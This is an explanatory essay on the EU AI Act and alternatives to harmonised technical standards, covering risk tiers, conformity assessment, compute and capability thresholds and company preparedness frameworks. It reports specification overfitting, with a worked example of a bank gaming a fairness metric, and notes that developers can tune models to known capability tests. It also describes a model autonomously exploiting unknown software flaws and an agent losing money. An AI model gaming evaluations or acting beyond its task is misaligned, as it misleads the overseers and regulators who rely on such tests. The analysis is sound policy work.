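# Alternatives to technical standards as a basis for regulating AI

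## Technical standards and the other grounds on which AI can be regulated

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on a way to make, test or manage something. Standards are voluntary, but a law can give one force by treating products that meet it as complying with the law. The European Union regulates lifts, toys and medical devices this way. In 2024 it extended the method to artificial intelligence with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. Under the Act, a developer (whoever builds a model or system; the Act says "provider") can demonstrate that a system is lawful by showing that it meets certain European standards.

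A regulatory basis is the fact about an AI system, its use or its maker on which a legal duty or permission depends. Some laws and proposals use facts other than compliance with technical standards, such as whether a system scores borrowers or whether a model can write working malicious software.

Any such rule has to specify its trigger (the condition that brings a product under it), what the maker must then do, and what counts as proof of having done it. The law on lifts, for example, applies to machines that carry people between the floors of a building, and it requires that the cabin not fall. The proof may be an inspector's certificate, or evidence that the manufacturer followed a standard for cables and brakes. Lawmakers have choices at each point. They can tie the trigger to a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what lawmakers care about, such as the amount of computation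 used to train a model. They can prescribe the maker's steps, or write an outcome-based rule, which states the result and leaves the means to the firm.

Under the AI Act, standards are mainly a way to show compliance. The Act itself sets the requirements, and standards do not determine which systems it covers. A proposal to regulate AI by its capabilities or risks may therefore leave the role of standards unchanged. For example, a capability test could determine whether a system is regulated, while a standard could still be used to show that the system complies.

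### The risk tiers of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems by the danger of their use into four levels, which the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes. The top level covers nine forbidden practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I of the Act), such as an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that the Commission can amend within limits and that includes sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring applicants for credit. Classification usually depends on the system's intended purpose, as stated by its developer. Limited-risk systems carry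 transparency duties, such as labelling artificial images, and minimal-risk systems carry almost no duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and on which other companies build their own systems.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The EU has divided the work of regulating products between legislators and standards bodies since 1985, when it adopted its "New Approach" to product law, as the European Ombudsman recounts in papers from an inquiry into AI standards. Legislators write the essential requirements in general terms. Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set these requirements for high-risk AI. They cover how the developer manages risk, selects data, documents and logs the system, informs its users, lets people oversee it, and keeps it accurate and secure. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but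 gives no figure.

The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies to supply the detail. In May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, it sent its request on AI to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. It sent an updated request in June 2025, after the Act had become law. Standards bodies are free to refuse such requests, but CEN and CENELEC accepted.

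JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its members come from industry, civil society and universities, and anyone who wants to take part applies through a national standards body, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the process. The committee's openness is in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more of it in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

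A standard adopted by CEN and CENELEC has no special legal effect until the Commission has assessed it and, if satisfied, cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Citation gives a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request to give detail to a law's requirements, the presumption of conformity. Authorities then take a system that follows the standard to meet the law unless someone shows otherwise. *Art. 40 AI Act* (ai-act-law.eu) applies this presumption only as far as the standard covers the requirement in question, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption that a system meets the accuracy requirement. A developer may also ignore the standard and show compliance by other means, but it must then make the whole case itself.

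Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which for most high-risk uses the developer carries out itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, seven of the eight areas in Annex III follow an "internal control" procedure with no outside assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, sets out what this involves. The developer must verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act, examine its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the essential requirements, and verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system in use match that documentation.

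For biometric systems, the remaining area of Annex III, standards can affect who checks the system as well as what the developer has to show. A developer that has applied the harmonised standards in full may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. If the standards do not exist, or the developer has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body (unless it can rely on the Commission's own specifications, described below). A similar rule governs AI inside products such as lifts. Where the product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following standards, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all of the Act's essential requirements.

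The Act has a fallback for the case where standards fail. *Article 41* on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules of its own. Two conditions must hold together:

- the standards bodies have refused the request, missed its deadline, delivered something that does not comply with it, or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights;
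- the Official Journal cites no harmonised standard for the requirements concerned, and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to depart from because a developer that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once a harmonised standard on the same requirements is listed in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

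### The standards that exist, and the delay of 2026

One AI Act standard has completed the route: EN 18286 on quality management, which covers how a developer organises responsibility, documentation and control over a system's life. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a standard that "changes everything". That overstates its effect, because the standard concerns the developer's organisation, the subject of Article 17, and a well-run company can still build an inaccurate system. It is also open to argument how much the presumption adds here, since Article 40 attaches it, for high-risk systems, to the essential requirements of Articles 8 to 15, which do not include Article 17.

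CEN and CENELEC missed both the original April 2025 deadline for the other standards and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026. The remaining standards were still in development on that date, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It instead points developers of these models to a voluntary Code of Practice, which helps them comply but carries no presumption of conformity.

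The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. According to the preamble, this was partly because standards were late. Common specifications and guidance were also late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment systems.

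The Commission's original proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if JTC 21 has not finished the standards. Developers would then have to prove compliance through common specifications, if the Commission has adopted any, or by their own argument.

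The amendment also has a transitional rule. If a developer lawfully put a high-risk system on the market or into service before the new date, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only gained time, because the Act overregulates high-risk systems and the amendment left this largely unchanged. The record supports her description, at least on standards. The legislators kept the presumption of conformity and the rules on common specifications as they were. They also told the Commission to request more standards, so that one set of documents could help a manufacturer comply with both the AI Act and the law on its product.

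### Defining what a rule covers

Any law regulating AI has to say what it applies to. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* that drafters should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to do this. A legal definition, in his view, should not be over-inclusive, covering cases the rule has no reason to reach, or under-inclusive, missing cases it ought to reach. It should also be precise enough to show whether a given case falls inside it, and practicable enough for officials and courts to apply without unreasonable effort. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important of these requirements.

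The AI Act's definition illustrates the difficulty. A gloss in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", that "may" adapt after deployment, and that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Adaptation is therefore optional, and the autonomy criterion excludes very little. A spam filter that has learned from examples qualifies, and so does a program that moves money. The Act would be badly over-inclusive if it imposed its heavy duties on every system that met this definition, so it uses the definition only as an outer boundary and leaves the tiers to do most of the selection.

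Schuett proposes starting with the risks that lawmakers want to reduce and then identifying their main causes. He suggests three kinds: technical approaches, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results); applications, such as facial recognition; and capabilities, such as the ability to interact physically with the environment. Annex III, which lists applications, already partly follows this approach. But each kind has problems meeting the tests. Reinforcement learning is fairly easy to identify, but developers use it for harmless game-playing programs as well as for dangerous systems. An application is easy to name, but a general-purpose model has no single application. A capability stays with a model however it is used, but somebody has to measure it.

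Lawmakers can also combine these grounds, as the EU did in its new ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent. A developer breaks the ban by marketing a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. It also breaks the ban if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Without this second test, a developer could avoid the ban by describing its product as a photo editor. The second test is less precise, however, because whoever applies it must judge which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

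### Four criteria other than conformity with a standard

Proposals for a different regulatory basis look mostly to four kinds of fact.

- **Capability.** A rule can depend on what a system is able to do, usually through a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra duties begin.
- **Goals.** It can depend on the goals a system might pursue, which regulators would have to infer largely from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice, as distinct from what it is able to do.
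- **Action on the world.** It can depend on how much a system does without human approval and on its affordances, the things its surroundings allow it to do, such as a tool, a permission or network access.
- **Risk of harm.** It can depend on the harm that may follow, which regulators would compare with a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that they will accept.

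The four grounds overlap. Estimating harm requires some idea of what the system can do and what it has access to, and a capability may matter little if the system can only display text to one employee.

### An example: a bank's loan agent

Suppose a bank in the EU licenses a general-purpose model from an AI company and uses it to build an AI agent for personal loans. An AI agent is a system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. When a customer applies for a loan, this agent gathers the documents it needs, such as payslips and bank statements. It decides on its own whether to grant loans of up to 20,000 euros, and sends the payment for those it approves. Bank staff handle larger loans.

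Under the AI Act, the bank is both the developer of the agent and its deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. The AI company is the developer of the model and is responsible for it under the chapter on general-purpose models. The agent is high-risk because Annex III (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons. The bank could not avoid this classification by calling the agent a general office assistant that also processes loans. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines, which were in draft in May 2026, treat the whole of a broad-purpose system as high-risk if one of its functions is a high-risk use.

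The essential requirements apply from 2 December 2027. If the bank launches the agent before then, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The bank carries out the conformity assessment itself, since credit is one of the areas under internal control. As of October 2026, it could use the harmonised standard EN 18286 for its quality management, but there was no cited standard for the agent's accuracy or for human oversight of its decisions.

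The payments don't affect this classification. A program that only calculated a credit score, and left the decision and the transfer to a clerk, would be in the same tier as the agent. The bank would have to consider the payments later, when it assessed the system's risks under Article 9. If an agent had the same model and the same access to the bank's accounts but lent only to companies, it would fall outside the credit entry in Annex III, which covers only natural persons.

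## The arguments against and for relying on standards

Under the presumption of conformity, meeting a standard written by a private committee counts as evidence that a system is lawful. Critics question either whether this evidence is good enough or whether the committee should have the right to define it.

### Following the process without avoiding the harm

Many of the AI Act's requirements are duties to carry out a procedure, such as assessing risks, keeping documentation or logging events. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that compliance with such rules tends to become a "binary tick-box activity". A regulator can confirm that a developer ran its tests, completed its documentation and reported its incidents without judging whether any of this made the system safer. The effect on safety depends on how well the people who chose the procedures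 predicted which ones would prevent harm. A bank could keep perfect logs of its loan agent and train the staff who watch it, yet still turn away good customers because nobody had tested the agent on self-employed applicants, who have no payslips.

Reed and colleagues also find the Act both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Its fixed procedures may not suit the real risks of a particular use, and it does not cover risks that nobody foresaw in 2024. Their example is deepfakes, which do not fit neatly into the high-risk categories. The ban on systems that make sexual images without consent has since closed part of that gap. A better standard would not have closed it, because the gap was in the Act's own categories.

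The obvious alternative is an outcome-based rule, and Reed and colleagues describe an example from data protection law. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

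The same paper shows, however, that outcome-based rules become less strict in practice. Regulators issue guidance on how firms should act, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance need only correct the failure for the future. Firms respond mainly by setting up governance systems, which can reduce a risk but not remove it, so regulators find it hard to justify heavy penalties for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues call the resulting level of duty "due diligence", which is more than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. A law based on outcomes can therefore end up close to the procedural checks it was meant to replace.

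Standards can also set requirements for the product itself. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission said its checklist for reviewing AI standards calls for reproducible tests and for requirements that concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of its maker. EN 18286, on quality management, is mainly about the company, so the unfinished standards on accuracy and robustness will be a better test of what meeting a standard can prove about a product. If a standard named ways to measure accuracy but set no pass mark, the developer would still decide what is accurate enough.

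In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find the Act's performance measures of accuracy, consistency and robustness conceptually ill-suited to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Of the three, they find that robustness comes closest to what matters.

### Specification overfitting

Nobody can measure fairness or robustness directly, so developers have to measure a proxy, such as the difference in error rates between two groups. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, call such a proxy a specification metric. They use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where a system improves on that metric but gets worse at its main task or at some other requirement.

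Suppose a standard measured a loan agent's fairness by comparing approval rates, and allowed a gap of five percentage points between two groups. A bank's agent approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 450 of 1,000 from the other, a gap of 15 points. The bank could look for the cause, find that the agent undervalues income from part-time work, and correct it. Or it could make the agent approve another 100 people from the second group, chosen at random from those it had refused. The gap would fall to five points and the agent would pass. But some of those 100 people could not repay their loans, and the agent would still refuse others in the group who could.

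According to Roth and colleagues, the AI Act depends on the unstated assumptions that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system to meet a specification will not harm its overall performance. The second point is somewhat overstated, because the Act's requirements apply together. If a bank made an AI agent fairer by the specified metric but much less accurate, the agent would still have to meet the accuracy requirement in Article 15.

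Their evidence comes from a survey of 74 research papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured some property besides performance on the main task. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the system on the extra metric, and 48 examined how such attempts affected other measures. But 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the metric while building a system, and only one made a concrete recommendation for improving a system overall. These figures describe research habits, not how often overfitting occurs in products or how much damage it does.

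A standards committee can reduce the problem by requiring several metrics at once, which exposes gains on one metric made at the expense of another. But neither this nor a different basis for regulation can eliminate the problem, because a developer that knows how a regulator will measure dangerous capabilities can tune a model to that test too.

A poor metric does more harm because complying with a standard has legal consequences. Roth and colleagues expect that people harmed by a system that complies with harmonised standards will find it much harder to prove that the product was defective. They were writing about the proposed version of the EU's new product liability rules, which would have required courts to take product safety requirements into account.

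### Who decides questions of rights

The European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that CEN and CENELEC will face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones because the AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights. A committee writing a standard for loan agents, for example, might have to decide how much more often an agent may wrongly refuse creditworthy people from one group than from another. The committee can use statistics to measure the difference, but it has to use its own judgment to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

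These choices have legal force. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", although private organisations write them. Consumer groups therefore want tighter limits. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check that any bill relying on harmonised standards does not delegate lawmaking to the standards bodies.

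The main defence of relying on standards is that public authorities keep control over the result. But in January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, that it was "not responsible" for the content CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it (European Commission, 2025). The Ombudsman found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's rulings, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

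In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting of standards. It requests and cites standards, and seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without taking part in the drafting. Once a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission has already used its power of review. In February 2025, it examined all the draft AI standards and found problems with their technical detail, scope and how they fitted together. It also rejected an international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet Article 17, partly because "risk" has a fundamentally different meaning in that standard than in the Act.

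The Commission acknowledges that this control is limited. It may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law's essential requirements. Many different standards could satisfy a requirement as vague as "appropriate" accuracy, and the committee chooses among them. Abolishing the standards would leave that choice to each developer, until a regulator or a court intervened, rather than return it to elected legislators. The objection is therefore a reason for legislators to settle more of these questions in the law.

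### Industry influence and closed meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. Gardhouse and colleagues partly share this concern and argue that industry's involvement could weaken the limits that standards place on AI agents.

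There is little evidence for or against industry dominance. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no official figures. It cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The independents could include consultants with clients in the technology industry, and the complaint wanted such ties disclosed. A headcount also does not show who writes the drafts or who can afford to attend every meeting.

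Some of the outsiders hold leading positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for part of this. Its average annual grants for work on standards of all kinds range from 366,000 euros for the trade unions to 1.65 million euros for Small Business Standards. Even so, the Commission concedes that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

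It also defends industry's role in drafting standards, because the work requires people who know how the technology is built and companies are the main users of the standards.

The complaint about secrecy is better supported. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert, but not who employs that person. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations cooperating in the work. The Commission argues that the public has no special claim to these documents, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It also argues that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

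The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems. But a committee could publish its members' employers without excluding anyone. The Commission said only that the effect of this narrower proposal on CEN and CENELEC's business model "would have to be assessed".

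The European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission in April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She welcomed its detailed answers but said that transparency remained an important issue. The Court had ruled that the public interest requires access to finished standards, but it had not decided whether the same is true of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

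The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, having found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later she announced that she had asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed. That request supports the view that the process is too closed.

### Slow drafting and changing products

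The missed deadlines of 2025 show that the process is slow, and attempts to speed it up have drawbacks. A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment, and then a formal vote of the national members. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that AI standards could skip the vote if the enquiry had a positive result. The drafters would then deal with the comments in the next version, after the standard had been published. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary, but it weakens one of the Commission's answers to the complaint about closed meetings, which is that outsiders can comment on drafts during the enquiry.

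A standard may also describe a product that changes after the developer has tested it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. They contrast this with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. By December 2025, with newer models and better oversight tools, the agent was doing much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved greatly since then, but the comparison still shows that good results in one setting may not carry over to another.

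The Act requires developers to plan how they will monitor a high-risk system once it is in use, and a standard can set out how to do this. Such a standard can stay useful when the product changes because it prescribes a method of monitoring rather than a particular result. This is an advantage of the process rules that Reed and colleagues criticise. A standard with a precise test and a pass mark gives better evidence about the current system, but it goes out of date sooner.

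Alternatives to standards are not necessarily faster to write. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the high-risk duties will not begin until December 2027. A regulator can amend its own guidance more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute, but the Commission's guidance on the high-risk rules was late too.

### What standards offer

Standards appeal to companies mainly because they provide legal certainty. A developer that follows a cited standard knows in advance what evidence the authorities will accept, and the same evidence counts in every EU country. This matters most to small firms, which may lack the lawyers and test engineers to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means. Following harmonised standards is voluntary, but the European Ombudsman notes that it can be the only practical way for a company to show that its product complies.

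Standards make compliance easier for authorities to check, because an official can verify it without making a qualitative judgement. Reed and colleagues criticise this feature, but it also allows a small agency to supervise many companies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that effective oversight of AI agents needs deep technical expertise, which governments currently struggle to pay for. A regulator that had to judge the real effects of every system would need far more of that expertise. Easier checking is of little use if it gives false assurance, however, so the benefit is greatest where experience has already shown that the prescribed steps work.

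Another argument for standards is that they help trade, since international standards let a company prepare one set of evidence for several markets. This argument is weaker for AI than for older products. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows it for customers elsewhere gains no presumption of conformity from it in the EU and must do additional work.

Standards also give people a common way to measure AI systems. If one bank reports how often its loan agent wrongly refuses applicants and another reports only its agent's overall accuracy, a regulator cannot compare the two agents. A shared test would allow the comparison, even if the standard set no limit on errors. Common rules on logging would also help investigators reconstruct what an agent did before a loan went wrong.

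A standard could also make clear who is responsible for what. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which only the company that builds a model knows its weaknesses, and only the customer knows how it will be used. Contracts could require them to share this information, but confidentiality makes that harder, and the customer may not know what to ask for. A standard could list the test results and known failures that an AI company must disclose to a customer such as a bank. After a failure, it would then be easier to establish whether the AI company had withheld a warning or the bank had ignored one.

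### Standards as tools and standards as proof

Slow drafting and industry influence are problems whatever legal role standards play. If companies steer a committee towards a test that makes their products look better than they are, the test will mislead a regulator even if passing it has no legal effect. And if a standard is published three years late, nobody can use it in the meantime.

Box-ticking is mainly a problem when standards serve as proof of compliance. A checklist for testing a loan agent helps the bank's engineers, and it does harm only when the authorities accept the completed checklist in place of evidence about how the agent treats applicants. Leaving value judgements to a standards committee is also mainly a problem when standards serve as proof. The committee can specify how to measure wrongful refusals while Parliament or a regulator sets the limit on them. Secrecy matters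 more in that case too, since the Ombudsman based her concern partly on the standards' status as EU law.

Specification overfitting arises wherever a developer gains by scoring well on a known metric. The presumption of conformity strengthens that incentive, but any other rule that granted permissions or exemptions based on test scores would also create it.

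## Regulating by what a system can do

A rule based on capability applies to a system because of what it can do, whatever its developer says it is for. Lawmakers name a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and set a capability threshold, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. If testing shows that a system reaches the threshold, its developer takes on extra duties, which might include guarding the system against theft, limiting who may use it or reporting incidents to a regulator.

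Much depends on the test's design, including the network, the tools the system gets, how long it may try and how many successes count as a pass. A standards committee could settle these details.

### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The AI Act takes this approach to the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has "systemic risk" if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the data set, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* sets out. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

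Article 3 of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. A level of hacking skill that put a model among the most advanced in 2025 may be ordinary by the end of 2026, although it is just as dangerous to a hospital with old software.

Abilities spread quickly from the leading models to others. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a comparison of models on 70 hacking tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, matched the best closed models of four to five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautions that this result does not predict whether downloadable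 models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models have made since. Still, a fixed threshold would apply to models that catch up later, while a threshold defined relative to the current leading models might not.

Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication). Unlike the presumption of conformity described earlier, this one works against the developer. The developer can contest the classification, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary on Technology's Legal Edge.

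### Estimating a model's training compute

A common estimate needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer needs about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

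Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and a smaller one with 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

- Larger model: 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵
- Smaller model: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴

The larger model exceeds the threshold by 80 per cent, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The smaller model used about a third of the threshold amount of training compute, and its developer would need to train it on almost 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The presumption therefore does not apply to the smaller model, even if it does as well as the larger one on a hacking test.

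The smaller model could still legally count as having systemic risk, because the computation threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission could use the hacking test and other evidence to classify or designate it. But somebody would first have to run the test and bring the result to the Commission's attention, whereas the developer of the larger model must notify the Commission itself.

A model's size alone can also be misleading. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate of training operations counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is also below the threshold.

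### Why the law counts computation

Computation has the advantage that a developer knows the figure early, whereas a capability test can give a firm result only once there is a model to test. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. A developer can therefore usually tell before training ends whether the model will pass 10²⁵. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

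The figure is also fairly objective. Two officials with the same training records should arrive at roughly the same number, but two experts who test the same model for hacking skill may well disagree because they choose different targets or give the model different tools. The figure takes minutes to calculate, while specialists may need months to build a demanding test.

The weakness is that computation is only a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two changes. If better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability, a developer can match the larger model in the example with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stay under the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says the threshold should change over time to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and that benchmarks of capability should supplement it. Raising the threshold would spare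 developers whose models are no longer exceptional. Lowering it would catch smaller models that have become dangerous, but also many harmless ones.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, also breaks the link between computation and capability. The small model can gain much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address part of this problem by including the computation that went into the original when deciding whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. The same method would put a distilled copy of the 200-billion-parameter model above 10²⁵. But it works only if the developer knows how much computation the original took, and a company that trains its model on a competitor's answers may not know.

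A model's ability also depends on how much computation it uses after training. Many current models solve harder problems when they can reason for longer, try several approaches or check their own work. A user with a larger budget can therefore get more out of the same model, though Article 51's count of training operations stays the same.

Despite these faults, regulators can use the proxy as an inexpensive way to choose which models to examine first, and then test those models' abilities. It is a poor basis for a final judgement, especially for small models, where a low figure is weak evidence of what the model can do.

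### Capability thresholds set by AI companies

The leading AI companies have written thresholds that name abilities directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself, and it has two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open up new ones.

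For cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- Without human intervention, it can find flaws that nobody knew about, of all severity levels, in many "hardened real-world critical systems", and develop working attacks that use them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for a cyberattack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

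Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their frameworks on the same plan but defined the levels differently. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set no formal threshold for hacking but listed it as an ability to investigate further. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set a hacking threshold for models that could help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

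These definitions require different evidence. A tester can apply OpenAI's definition by watching whether a model breaks into a network. Applying Anthropic's weapons threshold means comparing what people can do with and without the model. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is partly a measure of risk, because applying it means estimating how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

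OpenAI's definition is the easiest of these to test, but it still leaves much to judgement. The framework does not define how many systems count as "many", and experts can disagree about when a system is "hardened", meaning strengthened against attack. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

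*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside security firm Irregular, is more cautious. Irregular found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies may have tested different targets or given the model different access. Both results can be correct, but a regulator could not tell from the threshold's wording whether Irregular's finding counts against the Critical rating. A law would need to describe a hardened target in some detail, including its software updates, access controls and monitoring.

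*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. It adds that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. The lack of a planned response became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

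OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and added monitoring that can stop it mid-task. It then concluded that these safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The threshold affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI chose the level, ran the decisive tests and judged its own safeguards. It can also change the consequences of crossing the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and that the 2025 update left room for releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

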